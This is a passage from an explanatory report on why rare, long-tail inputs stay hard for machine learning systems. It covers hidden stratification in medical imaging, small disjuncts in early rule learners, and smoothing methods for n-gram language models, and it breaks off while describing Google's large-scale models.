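# Rare inputs in machine learning: why the long tail has stayed hard

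## What a tail input is and why average accuracy hides it

A tail input is one of a kind that appears rarely or never in a machine learning system's training data. For a program that names the animals in photographs, a cow standing in a field is an ordinary input, while a horse half out of the frame in an infrared photograph taken at night is a tail input. Learning systems do well on inputs similar to those that are common in their training data and fail more often on tail inputs.

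The word "tail" comes from the shape of a graph. If you rank the kinds of input from most to least common and plot how often each occurs, the curve drops steeply through a few common kinds, the head, then stays low and nearly flat across many rare ones, the tail. A distribution is long-tailed when those rare kinds together hold a substantial share of the probability. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that image and text data usually have this shape.

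### Training and testing on an average

A system of this sort starts from a training set: examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled with species. A loss function turns each answer the model gives into a number, larger for worse answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the mean of those numbers as low as possible. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, write this for N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model f with parameters θ and a loss L:

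θ* = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Average-loss training is formally called empirical risk minimisation, one of two principles of learning that Vapnik compares in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Each of the N training examples has the same weight, 1/N, so a kind of input with a thousand examples has a thousand times the influence of a kind with one.

Developers then measure the model on a test set, which they kept out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the routine to splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the test part.

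Using a test score to predict performance in use assumes that the training examples, the test examples and later inputs all come from the same distribution. Feldman's mathematical model makes this assumption by drawing the training set from a distribution D and measuring error on a fresh draw from D. If the assumption holds, test accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy in use, but only of the average. If it fails, which researchers call distribution shift, test accuracy may not be a fair estimate of even the average.

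### Four things called a tail

People use the word "tail" for at least four different things, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes an entire class is rare. The North American Camera Trap Images collection holds 3.7 million wildlife photographs in 48 animal classes. More than half of the photographs show domestic cows, while some classes have fewer than 20 images.

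A common class can also contain rare subpopulations, groups of similar inputs that the labels do not separate. Feldman reproduces a plot that sorts the images of buses and people in one collection by which parts of the bus or person are visible. A few views make up much of the data, and many others are rare. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a dangerous case in a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, which is the treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and the model had evidently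 learned to rely on it, so it performed worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

An input may instead come from a setting that training never covered. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained a classifier on the NACTI camera-trap collection and scored 99.40% on test images from that collection, with 99.22% on its tail classes. These scores may overstate the model's accuracy, because camera traps shoot in bursts and a random split can put near-duplicate frames into both the training and the test set. On photographs from a separate collection, covering nine of the tail classes, the same model scored 52.55%. It recognised none of the 427 wild turkeys and none of the 63 horses, most of which it labelled as cows or red deer. Those two classes had few training examples, so both rarity and the new setting contributed to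 the result. But the model also identified only 0.05% of the wild boar in a third collection, even though boar was one of the most common classes in training, which shows that having many examples of a class does not ensure accuracy when the setting changes.

Finally, an adversary may choose an input to cause an error. Li and colleagues cite a slightly altered stop sign that a model classifies as a speed limit sign. Such an image might never occur by chance, so its natural frequency doesn't predict how often a system will encounter it. That depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

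Mislabelled examples are sometimes grouped with tail inputs, but they should be treated separately. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an unusual picture of a horse with a picture of a horse that someone labelled "donkey". More data of the same kind helps with the unusual horse, while the wrong label needs to be cleaned from the data. A model's confidence does not distinguish the two cases. D'souza and colleagues built training sets with 20% atypical and 20% mislabelled images, and under plain training the model gave both groups the same range of low scores. A developer who trains the model more heavily on all low-confidence examples will therefore reinforce some wrong labels.

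### A worked example

Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of input, and the kind ranked r occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/r. This is a Zipf distribution, and Feldman uses one of this size as a numerical illustration. The frequencies must add up to one, so each is 1/r divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000, which is about 11.4. The most common kind then makes up 8.8% of all inputs, while the kind ranked 10,000 makes up 0.00088%.

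| Ranks | Share of all kinds | Share of probability | Expected appearances of the last kind in the band, in 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.2% | 46% | 44 |
| 101 to 10,000 | 19.8% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 80% | 14% | 0.09 |

A model that is perfect on the 10,000 most common kinds and always wrong on the rest scores about 86%, even though it fails on four fifths of the kinds. A model that failed only on the 20,000 rarest kinds would lose 4.5 points of accuracy, about half of what it would lose by failing only on the most common kind.

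A test set drawn from the same distribution will not reveal this. A test of 10,000 inputs measures the overall score of 86% to within a point, but it has only about an 8% chance of including any input of the kind ranked 10,000th. A developer would need about 11 million test inputs to expect a hundred examples of that kind.

Training has the same proportions built in. Removing a 1% error rate on the commonest kind lowers the average error by as much as completely fixing a hundred kinds of around rank 10,000. That does not mean a large model ignores its rare training examples. Feldman notes that deep learning systems typically fit 95 to 100% of their training data, oddities included. The errors come on new inputs of kinds that training showed once or not at all, and in this example 50,000 samples would leave the kind ranked 10,000 out altogether about two times in three. (Why rare kinds cost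 so much data to learn is a question with its own theory.)

Real models carry over what they learned from similar kinds of input, sometimes surprisingly well, so their accuracy does not collapse at a fixed frequency rank. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of language models on rare words, accuracy dropped sharply from the most frequent words to the rarest, but it stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing even on words that had appeared exactly once in training. The gap between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones, so average accuracy can hide large differences in the tail between models that perform similarly on common inputs.

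Rare inputs and hard inputs overlap only partly. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), a study of navigation in city streets, found that 24% of the episodes on which its model did worst were rare, and 14% of the rare episodes were hard. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw the same mismatch in X-rays of limbs. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases but were easy to classify, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76, partly because its labels were poor and its signs subtle. Rarity raises the odds of failure, but a search limited to rare inputs will miss many failures.

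Finding the failures that an average hides requires dividing the test set into groups and scoring each one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to do this: labelling the subgroups in advance, having a radiologist read through the model's errors, and letting a clustering algorithm propose groups. Labelling in advance finds only subgroups the labeller thought of. The radiologist's reading revealed the chest-drain problem. Clustering partly recovered that group on the chest X-rays but did not produce a useful division of the limb X-rays. Seven years later, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the groups on which medical models fail still do not always match the patient information available to developers. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that larger language models have raised average performance while failures on rare knowledge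 persist, and that current evaluation practices obscure those failures.

### The stop sign

Tail inputs can involve familiar objects. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda, uses the example of stop signs. A car must stop for a sign that is tilted, half hidden, or displayed on a panel of LEDs. But it should disregard a sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, one printed on a shirt or the side of a bus, or one attached to an open gate or the raised arm of a toll booth.

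These cases pose two different problems. A tilted or hidden sign looks unusual but keeps its ordinary meaning, so better recognition might be enough. A sign on a shirt may look normal, and the car makes a mistake because it recognises the sign. Here the combination of sign and surroundings is rare, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of objects, so nobody can list them all.

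Hendrycks and colleagues add that models trained on massive datasets, including internet data and petabytes of driving data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), were still not robust to rare road scenes. They call this a "decades-long challenge" in passing and do not trace its history. The phrase is defensible for tail inputs in general, since researchers studying learned rules had described rare cases as an open problem in 1989. The claim about driving systems is five years old and does not cover how self-driving cars have performed since then.

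### When tail errors matter more than their frequency

Weighting each error by how often it occurs makes sense if all errors do about the same harm and inputs keep arriving at the rates seen in testing, but often neither is true.

The expected harm from a model is a sum over kinds of input, where each kind contributes its frequency times the model's error rate on it times the harm done by an error. Accuracy ignores how harmful each error is. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues observe that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so in medicine the most harmful errors tend to fall in the tail. Not every error there is serious, though, and they doubt that their own model's weakness on degenerative joint disease would hurt anyone, because the finding is seldom urgent.

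Reducing tail errors also has a downside. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a chest X-ray model with its default thresholds missed 87% of the rare findings in one large hospital dataset. More lenient thresholds for rare findings reduced that to 74%, but the model then flagged 19.3 rare findings per hundred studies instead of 6.4, and someone has to check those flags. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed finding, which accuracy doesn't measure.

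The number of queries also matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that gives only safe answers in a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million queries. A trial of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce about a hundred such failures daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al.) starts from the same point about scale.

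Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that failures too rare to find by random sampling can become much more likely when the input distribution shifts. An adversary is the extreme case, because someone who finds an input that causes a failure can send it as often as they like. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, training that lowers the average loss can leave the probability of a rare and very harmful event more or less uncontrolled.

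This report covers six attempts to handle tail inputs, roughly in order of date. The first, from 1989 to 2000, involved programs that learned explicit rules. The next two involved language models that had to assign a probability to word sequences they had never seen, and methods that give rare classes more weight in training. The last three involved image classifiers facing new settings, self-driving cars facing rare road events, and large language models asked for obscure facts. For each attempt, the report describes what it changed, what it gained on tail inputs, and where those gains stopped.

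## Rare cases in learned rules, 1989 to 2000

Many learning programs of the 1980s produced rules that a person could read. Fordham University's *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of research on the subject, gives the example of a program that learns what a "nice day" is from labelled examples. It might produce two rules:

- the temperature is warm and it is not raining; or
- the temperature is hot and there is a breeze.

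A day counts as nice if it matches either rule. In logic, a list of alternatives joined by "or" is a disjunction, and each alternative is a disjunct. The size of a disjunct is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. Suppose the training set contains 60 nice days that were warm and dry and 3 that were hot and breezy. The first rule has size 60 and the second has size 3, so the second is a small disjunct, or small rule.

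The program CN2 wrote if-then rules directly, while ID3 built a decision tree. ID3 split the training examples by the value of one attribute, then kept splitting each group by other attributes until everything in a group had the same label. Quinlan (1991) explains in *Improved Estimates for the Accuracy of Small Disjuncts* that each path from the top of the tree to a final group is one rule. The groups shrink with every split, so a rule for an unusual case is often based on a handful of examples.

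Because the rules were readable, researchers could also find the rule responsible for each test error and count the training examples behind that rule. An overall accuracy score does not provide this information.

### The 1989 study and its remedies

Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, compared small and large rules in two domains and found that the small ones were much less accurate. In one domain, the program had to decide whether a chess endgame position was won, with a king and rook against a king and a pawn one square from promotion. According to Fordham University, ID3's rules of size five or less covered 12% of the examples and made 57% of the errors. By those figures, the small rules were wrong nearly ten times as often as the rest.

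The simplest remedy is to delete the small rules, but Holte and colleagues found that the program then misclassified the inputs those rules had covered even more often. Once an input's rule is gone, the program classifies it by another rule or a default. In the nice-day example, the program without its second rule would label every hot, breezy day "not nice", and an unreliable rule for those days may be better than none.

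A more selective remedy is to test each small rule and delete only those that look unreliable. The trouble is that a small rule provides very little evidence to test. If a rule covers n training examples and gets e of them wrong, a standard estimate of its true error rate, the Bayes-Laplace formula, is

(e + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula estimates an error rate of 1/3 for a rule with one example and no mistakes, and about 1% for a rule with 100 examples and no mistakes. This avoids treating a perfect record on one example as proof, but Quinlan showed that the number of examples alone is a poor guide to a rule's error rate. Suppose a rule is worthless, and the inputs that match it are a random draw from the population. It will still usually be right if it predicts the common class, but usually wrong if it predicts the rare one.

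Quinlan therefore adjusted the estimate using the class frequencies among similar training examples, defined as those that failed at most one of the rule's conditions. He tested this on six tasks, training on only 10% of the data so that the trees would have many small rules. In a thyroid dataset where the rare class made up 6% of examples, the original formula's error-rate estimates for small rare-class rules were off by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 21 for the adjusted version. Across the six tasks, the adjusted estimates for rare-class rules were still off by 17 to 25 points, which made them an unreliable basis for deciding which rules to delete. Ali and Pazzani's 1992 program, HYDRA, kept its small rules but gave less weight to unreliable ones. Fordham University reports that HYDRA outperformed the 1989 method on the chess endgame.

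Holte and colleagues worked mostly on a third remedy, making small rules more specific. ID3 was biased toward general rules, with only the conditions needed to separate the classes. That is reasonable when a rule covers hundreds of examples. When it covers three, many sets of conditions fit equally well, and the most general set will match many inputs that have little in common with those three. The opposite policy adds every condition that the covered examples share. If all three hot, breezy days were also dry and cloudless, the rule would require dry, cloudless weather too.

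The specific rules had much lower error rates but matched fewer inputs. The large rules handled the inputs that the specific rules no longer matched, and their error rate rose, so the overall error rate stayed about the same. A version that added conditions more selectively did not clearly lower the overall rate either, and the problem remained open.

In 1994 Ting proposed a method that kept the predictions of large rules and replaced those of small ones. It used C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, to find which rule a new input matched. If that rule was small, a second program called IB1 found the most similar training example and copied its label. This nearest-neighbour method is extremely specific, since each stored example acts as its own rule. When Ting defined small rules as the smallest ones that together covered 30% of the training examples, the combination beat each program alone on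 nine domains and did marginally worse on three.

Those results are probably too favourable. In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Gary Weiss points out that Ting tried several cut-offs for "small" and reported the ones that scored best on the test data. A fair test would have chosen the cut-off on separate data. Carvalho and Freitas later replaced the nearest-neighbour step with a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and selects candidate rules, but their gains also appeared only under certain definitions of "small". Weiss concludes that all these efforts produced marginal improvements at best.

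### Telling a rare case from a mistake

A rule that covers only a few training examples may describe a rare case or an error in the data. If one hot, still day in the training set is labeled "nice", it could be a real exception or a clerical error, and the program has only that one example to decide from.

In *Small Disjuncts in Action*, Danyluk and Provost (1993) used machine learning to produce rules for diagnosing faults in a telephone network's local loop, the lines that connect customers to the exchange. According to a summary from Fordham University, small rules were necessary for high accuracy despite their high error rate, but the program could not learn to diagnose the faults when the training data was noisy. Danyluk and Provost said this was because noise was hard to tell from true exceptions and because errors in measurement and labelling were often systematic. A learning program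 can mistake systematic errors for real patterns.

Nobody could check this explanation directly on the telephone data, because nobody knew which examples were true exceptions. Weiss (1995), in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, generated artificial data instead. Each example had five attributes with values of 0 or 1, which gives 32 possible cases, and the label depended on whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Weiss made the two commonest cases 16 times as frequent as each of the 16 rarest. The rarest cases together still supplied a sixth of all examples. He then trained C4.5 under several conditions and measured the error rate separately for each level of frequency:

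| Relative frequency of each case | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random noise in the attributes | 15.5% | 16.7% | 20.3% | 22.9% | 36.0% |
| One attribute missing, no noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 85% |
| Only 125 training examples, no noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 26.3% |

The first two rows come from training sets of 1,000 examples, large enough to include all 32 cases, so the errors there are not due to missing cases. Noise causes errors by making common cases look like rare ones. In Weiss's example, case 11111 is 100 times as frequent as 01111. If noise flips an attribute 2% of the time, about two corrupted copies of 11111 will appear as 01111 for every genuine 01111. If the two cases have different labels, the program learns the wrong label for the rare one. A missing attribute has a similar effect, because two cases that differed only in that attribute become identical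 and the more common one determines the label.

Missing examples could explain the error rate in the last row without any noise. A case in the rarest group has about a 27% chance of being absent from 125 random examples, which is close to that group's error rate.

The odd-or-even labels are a severe test because changing any one attribute changes the label. Weiss also used a gentler rule, which labelled each example by whether it had more 0s or more 1s. The effect was in the same direction, but the error rate on the rarest cases with a missing attribute was 25% instead of 85%.

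To isolate the effect on learning, Weiss also put 5% noise in the training data and left the test data clean. With odd-or-even labels, the error rate was 6.3% when some cases were rare and zero when all 32 were equally common. He modelled systematic errors as noise that turned 0s into 1s but never the reverse. This noise was no more harmful than random noise, so he did not confirm the suspicion about systematic errors. He cautions that the results depend on the noise model, so they do not show what happened in the telephone data.

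Noise also creates small rules that match no real pattern. In *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, Weiss and Hirsh (1998) returned to the chess endgame, trained C4.5 on 200 positions and gave some positions the wrong label. Here they measured a rule's size by the number of test positions it classified correctly. When 10% of the labels were wrong, rules of size 100 or less covered three times as many positions as when all the labels were correct.

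They then stopped the program from forming groups of fewer than 20 training examples. This lowered the error rate when the labels were noisy but did not help on clean data, where the small groups were presumably genuine. So whether to trust a rule that covers few examples depends on how noisy the data is, which a developer often doesn't know. Feldman later proved a result about this dilemma for long-tailed data in general.

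### Thirty datasets

Most earlier studies that measured how much small rules contribute to a program's errors had covered only one or two datasets. In 2000, Weiss and Hirsh covered thirty in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, on subjects including thyroid disease, credit applications and blackjack. They defined a single number, called error concentration, to measure how far errors cluster in small rules.

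To compute error concentration, you sort the rules from smallest to largest and add them one at a time. At each step you plot the share of test errors so far against the share of correct answers so far. The curve follows the diagonal if size makes no difference and rises above it if small rules make more than their share of errors. Error concentration is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the total area above the diagonal. A value of 1 means the smallest rules make every error, 0 means size makes no difference overall, and a negative value means errors cluster in the large rules.

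On the Vote dataset, rules of size four or less gave 5% of the correct answers and 73% of the errors. The error concentration was 0.85, compared with an average of 0.47 over the thirty datasets. In ten of the datasets, the smallest rules that together gave 10% of the correct answers made more than half of the errors.

But the concentrations ranged from 0.87 on the chess endgame to 0.04 on a dataset where C4.5 was wrong 46% of the time. The ten datasets with the highest concentrations all had error rates below 10%. A program that has learned the common cases well makes most of its remaining errors on rare ones, while a program that hasn't makes errors on both. A second rule learner, RIPPER, had its ten highest concentrations on the same ten datasets, which suggests that the pattern comes more from the data than from C4.5.

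Weiss and Hirsh had switched off pruning for most of these tests. Pruning, then the most common way of dealing with small rules, cuts branches from a decision tree when their extra detail seems unlikely to hold up on new data. Turning it back on reduced the average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5%. They also calculated that the rate would fall from 18.4% to 15.2% if the smallest rules, covering 10% of the training examples, were as accurate as all the others. Pruning achieved a little over a quarter of that reduction, though they did not claim that anyone could achieve all of it.

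Pruning also made the large rules less accurate, because they took over examples that small rules had covered. Holte and colleagues had seen the same side effect when they made small rules more specific. The lost accuracy matters to someone who can choose which predictions to act on, such as a company that will contact only its most promising customers. Weiss found that the largest rules, taken until they covered half the training examples, had an error rate of 12.9% with pruning and 11.4% without it.

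### What more data did

The obvious answer to a shortage of examples is to collect more of them. Weiss reports what happened when C4.5 trained on 10%, 50% and 90% of each of the thirty datasets, without pruning:

| Share of data used for training | Average error rate | Average error concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.4% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 18.9% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.47 |

With nine times as much data, the error rate fell by five percentage points and the remaining errors became more concentrated in the small rules. This concentration rose in 27 of the 30 datasets.

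Weiss's explanation is that adding training data has two effects. More examples of common cases let the program form large, very accurate rules, so it makes fewer errors on those cases. The larger sample also includes rare cases that the smaller one missed entirely. Each has only one or two examples, so the program forms a new small rule for it, and that rule is error-prone like the other small rules. On the Vote data, the average size of the rule that handled a test example rose from 19 to 124 as the training data grew. For the examples that the program got wrong, the average rose only from 8.9 to 10.

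This does not mean that more data made the program worse on rare cases, because error concentration describes only how errors are distributed, and the total number of errors fell. Weiss and Hirsh also compared rules of the same size across training sets. Only four datasets had enough test examples for a valid comparison, and in the one they present, the smallest rules became significantly more accurate with more data. More data helped most with cases that were already common, and each larger sample brought in new rare cases.

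Part of the pattern comes from rare classes. When Weiss balanced the classes in 26 datasets, the average error concentration fell from 0.50 to 0.40. Most of the concentration remained, and rare cases within common classes are a likely reason. Balancing the classes does not directly address those cases.

The findings also depend on how a program represents what it learns. Weiss and Hirsh acknowledge that a concept that has many rare cases when written as rules might not have them when written in another form, and that neural networks have no disjuncts to count.

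## Word sequences never seen before: from smoothing to larger corpora

Rare cases came up now and then for rule learners, but they come up in almost every sentence for a program that predicts text. Most sentences longer than a few words are new, so counts from past text provide no direct evidence about them. Researchers who built language models had one advantage over those who worked on rules, because they could use a 1953 formula for how often something new will turn up.

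A language model assigns a probability to every string of words. Speech recognisers need one because different sentences can sound the same. Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (first published in 1996) gives the example of "it takes two" and "it takes too". The recogniser can't tell them apart by sound, so it picks the string that is more probable in English.

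The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it. Long histories almost never repeat, so an n-gram model, the dominant kind at the time, looks only at the last n − 1 words. A bigram model uses one preceding word and a trigram model uses two. If c(v w) is the number of times word w follows word v in the training text, and c(v) is the number of times v occurs, the simplest bigram estimate is

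P(w | v) = c(v w) / c(v)

In a longer version of the study, Chen and Goodman (1998) apply this to a training text of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". The new sentence "John read a book" gets a probability of about 0.06. "Cher read a book" gets zero, because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text, and one zero makes the whole product zero.

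A speech recogniser looks for the sentence s that maximises P(A | s) × P(s), where A is the recorded sound. If P(s) is zero, the recogniser will never choose s, however clearly the person spoke. Statistical translation systems had the same problem. Given a foreign sentence f, they looked for the English sentence e that maximised P(f | e) × P(e), so they could never produce a sentence to which the language model assigned a probability of zero.

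Unseen word pairs are very common. In his lecture slides *Machine Translation*, Koehn (2018) describes a text of about 30 million words whose vocabulary allows 7.5 billion different pairs. Even if no pair repeated, the text would contain only about 0.4% of them.

The obvious fix is to add one to every count. For a vocabulary of V words, the estimate becomes (c(v w) + 1) / (c(v) + V). With two possible outcomes, this is the Bayes-Laplace formula that Quinlan found unreliable for small rules. It gives "Cher read a book" a probability of about 0.00003 instead of zero. With a realistic vocabulary, however, it badly distorts the estimates for common sequences. Suppose the vocabulary has 65,000 words, and one word occurs 1,000 times and is followed by "the" 500 times. Adding one cuts the probability of "the" after that word from 50% to 0.8%, because the 65,000 added counts far outnumber the 1,000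 real ones.

### How much probability to set aside

A better method, the Good-Turing estimate, first estimates the total probability of unseen events. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is named after him and Alan Turing.

Take a sample of n items, remove one, and treat the rest as training data. The removed item is of a kind missing from the rest only if it was a singleton, a kind that appears exactly once in the sample. If you do this for every item in turn, you get an unseen kind N₁ times out of n, where N₁ is the number of singletons. This suggests that

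P(next item is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / n

The same result follows from algebra. If kind i has true probability pᵢ, the expected total probability of the kinds missing from n independent draws is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of singletons, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Corresponding terms differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to one for rare kinds. The estimate doesn't require knowing the pᵢ or how many kinds exist.

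In the ten-word sample "the dog saw the cat and the cat ran away", "the" appears three times, "cat" twice, and "dog", "saw", "and", "ran" and "away" once each. Five of the ten words are singletons, so the estimated chance that the next word is new is 5/10, or 50%. Ten words are too few for a precise estimate, but a high figure is reasonable for such a short text.

The same argument gives an adjusted count for kinds that did appear. If Nᵣ is the number of kinds seen exactly r times, then a kind seen r times should count as

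r* = (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ

In the ten-word sample, the formula lowers each singleton's count from 1 to 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. But it wrongly raises "cat" from 2 to 3, and wrongly cuts "the" from 3 to 0 because no word appears four times. Chen and Goodman note that the counts of counts, Nᵣ, usually need smoothing themselves before the formula is safe to use. The problem mostly affects high counts, where few kinds share the same count.

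On a large text, the formula works well for low counts. Koehn compares the adjusted counts for word pairs with how often the same pairs appeared, on average, in test text:

| Times seen in training | Number of word pairs | Adjusted count | Average count in test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,514,941,065 | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |
| 1 | 1,132,844 | 0.465 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 263,611 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 123,615 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
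| 5 | 49,254 | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 10 | 14,880 | 9.31 | 9.12 |

Word pairs seen once in training appeared, on average, less than half as often in the test text, so a raw count of one is a large overestimate. With 1.13 million such pairs in about 30 million words, the chance that the next pair is new is close to 4%.

Distribution shift can make the estimate too low. When a model trained on newspapers is used on telephone calls, more word pairs will be new than N₁/n predicts. The estimate also doesn't predict which new pairs will appear. It gives the same tiny count to each of the 7.5 billion unseen pairs, although most are nonsense and a few are ordinary English.

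### Dividing it among unseen sequences

Suppose neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" appears in the training text. Good-Turing and add-one smoothing both give the two pairs the same probability, but "burnish the" should be more likely because "the" is much more common than "thou". A model can fix this by using evidence from shorter sequences. In Koehn's example, a corpus contains neither "Scottish beer drinkers" nor "Scottish beer eaters", but the model can still compare "beer drinkers" with "beer eaters".

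One way to do this, which Jelinek and Mercer described in 1980, is to mix the two estimates:

P(w | v) = λ × c(v w)/c(v) + (1 − λ) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the overall frequency of w. The weight λ should be high when v appears thousands of times in the training text and low when it appears once. A developer has to choose the weights using text that was not used for the counts, because on the same text the best choice is always λ = 1, which gives unseen sequences zero probability again.

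Katz's method from 1987, called back-off, consults the shorter sequence only when the longer one is missing. For a pair seen r times,

P(w | v) = dᵣ × c(v w)/c(v) if r > 0
P(w | v) = α(v) × P(w) if r = 0

The discount dᵣ is roughly r*/r, so Good-Turing determines how much to take from pairs seen a few times. Katz suggested not discounting counts above five because they are reliable. The factor α(v) makes the probabilities after v add up to one. Suppose "burnish" occurs four times, each time before a different word, and d₁ is 0.5. The four observed words together keep half the probability. The other half goes to all the words never seen after "burnish", in proportion to how common they are, so "the" gets far more than "thou".

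However, a word's overall frequency can be misleading. Chen and Goodman illustrate this with "Francisco", which may be common in a corpus but appear only after "San". Suppose "Francisco" occurs 500 times, and "bucket" occurs 100 times, after 60 different words. If neither word follows "rusty" in the training text, backing off to overall frequency makes "rusty Francisco" five times as likely as "rusty bucket".

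Kneser and Ney's method, from 1995, replaces the overall frequency with a count of contexts:

P_context(w) = (number of different words that precede w) / (number of different word pairs in the text)

"Francisco" now counts once and "bucket" counts 60 times, so "rusty bucket" becomes 60 times as likely as "rusty Francisco". The model uses this distribution mainly when it has little or no evidence about the full pair, so the distribution should reflect how readily a word appears after words it hasn't followed before. The count for the pair "San Francisco" already covers its 500 occurrences.

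The full formula, in the version that Chen and Goodman prefer, is

P(w | v) = max(c(v w) − D, 0)/c(v) + [D × F(v)/c(v)] × P_context(w)

F(v) is the number of different words that follow v, and D is a fixed discount between 0 and 1. If "rusty" occurs ten times, followed by five different words, and D is 0.7, the formula subtracts 0.7 from the count of each of the five pairs, 3.5 in total, and distributes the resulting 35% of the probability according to P_context. A fixed discount is close to what Good-Turing gives. In Koehn's figures, Good-Turing reduces each count from two to ten by between 0.56 and 0.69.

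Kneser and Ney had derived the context count differently, by requiring the smoothed model to reproduce each word's overall frequency in the training text. If the model also gave "Francisco" a high probability after hundreds of other words, it would predict the word more often than it occurs.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still describes interpolated Kneser-Ney as a popular advanced method for smoothing n-grams. But the method ranks unseen pairs with the same first word only by how many different words the second word follows. If "idea" follows 300 different words and "bucket" follows 60, the model will rate "rusty idea" as five times as likely as "rusty bucket". Smoothing could give unseen sequences a sensible total probability and favour words that appear in many contexts, but it could not learn from the counts that buckets are more likely than ideas to be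 rusty.

### Chen and Goodman's comparison

By the mid-1990s, researchers had many smoothing methods but little evidence about which was best. Most earlier studies had compared only two methods, on one or two collections of text and with one training set size. Katz had tested his method on only 100 sentences, where its trigram score was 88, compared with 89 and 91 for two other methods (lower is better).

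Chen and Goodman varied these conditions systematically. They used the Brown corpus, which has about a million words of mixed English, and 250 million words of news text from three sources. They trained bigram and trigram models on varying amounts of text, up to about ten million sentences, tuned each method's settings on separate text, and tested on about 50,000 further words. For training sets of up to 50,000 sentences, they averaged the results of ten runs.

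Their measure was cross-entropy, the average over the test words of −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model assigned to each word. It equals the number of bits per word needed to compress the text using the model. Katz's test used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Cross-entropy penalizes tail failures more than accuracy does, since a single test word with zero probability makes it infinite. Once every probability is above zero, though, common sequences dominate cross-entropy, as they do accuracy.

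In the 1996 experiments, adding a constant to every count did badly, while Katz's method and a tuned version of Jelinek and Mercer's consistently did well. A more elaborate method by Church and Gale sorted pairs into groups and applied Good-Turing to each group. It did best for bigrams with a lot of training data but poorly elsewhere. Bad settings could worsen a method's results by more than its advantage over its rivals, which helps explain why the earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret.

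Chen and Goodman also tried two methods of their own, and both beat the existing ones on trigrams. One gives the shorter sequence more weight when many words have followed the current context exactly once, which is the Good-Turing idea applied to each context. It took about 50 lines of code, while Church and Gale's method took about 1,000.

The 1998 version added Kneser-Ney smoothing and broke the results down by how often each sequence had appeared in training. Katz's method did well on sequences with high counts, and Kneser-Ney was best on those with low counts. Chen and Goodman used this finding to modify Kneser-Ney, and their version beat every other method they tested. Choosing a better smoothing method lowered a speech recogniser's word error rate by up to one percentage point. This was a real gain and required no new data, but it was small for several decades of work.

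### Two trillion words

All these methods were ways to get more out of a fixed amount of text. By the 2000s the web provided much more text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes a system built at Google that trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), about 8,000 times as many as in the news text from the 1996 comparison. The largest models held up to 300 billion different n-grams.

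At that size, even the bookkeeping for Kneser-Ney is expensive, so Brants and colleagues tried something much cruder. If the training text contains the full sequence, the score of a word is its plain relative frequency, with no discount. If not, the model drops the earliest word of the context and multiplies the result by 0.4:

S(w | u v) = c(u v w)/c(u v) if c(u v w) > 0
S(w | u v) = 0.4 × S(w | v) otherwise

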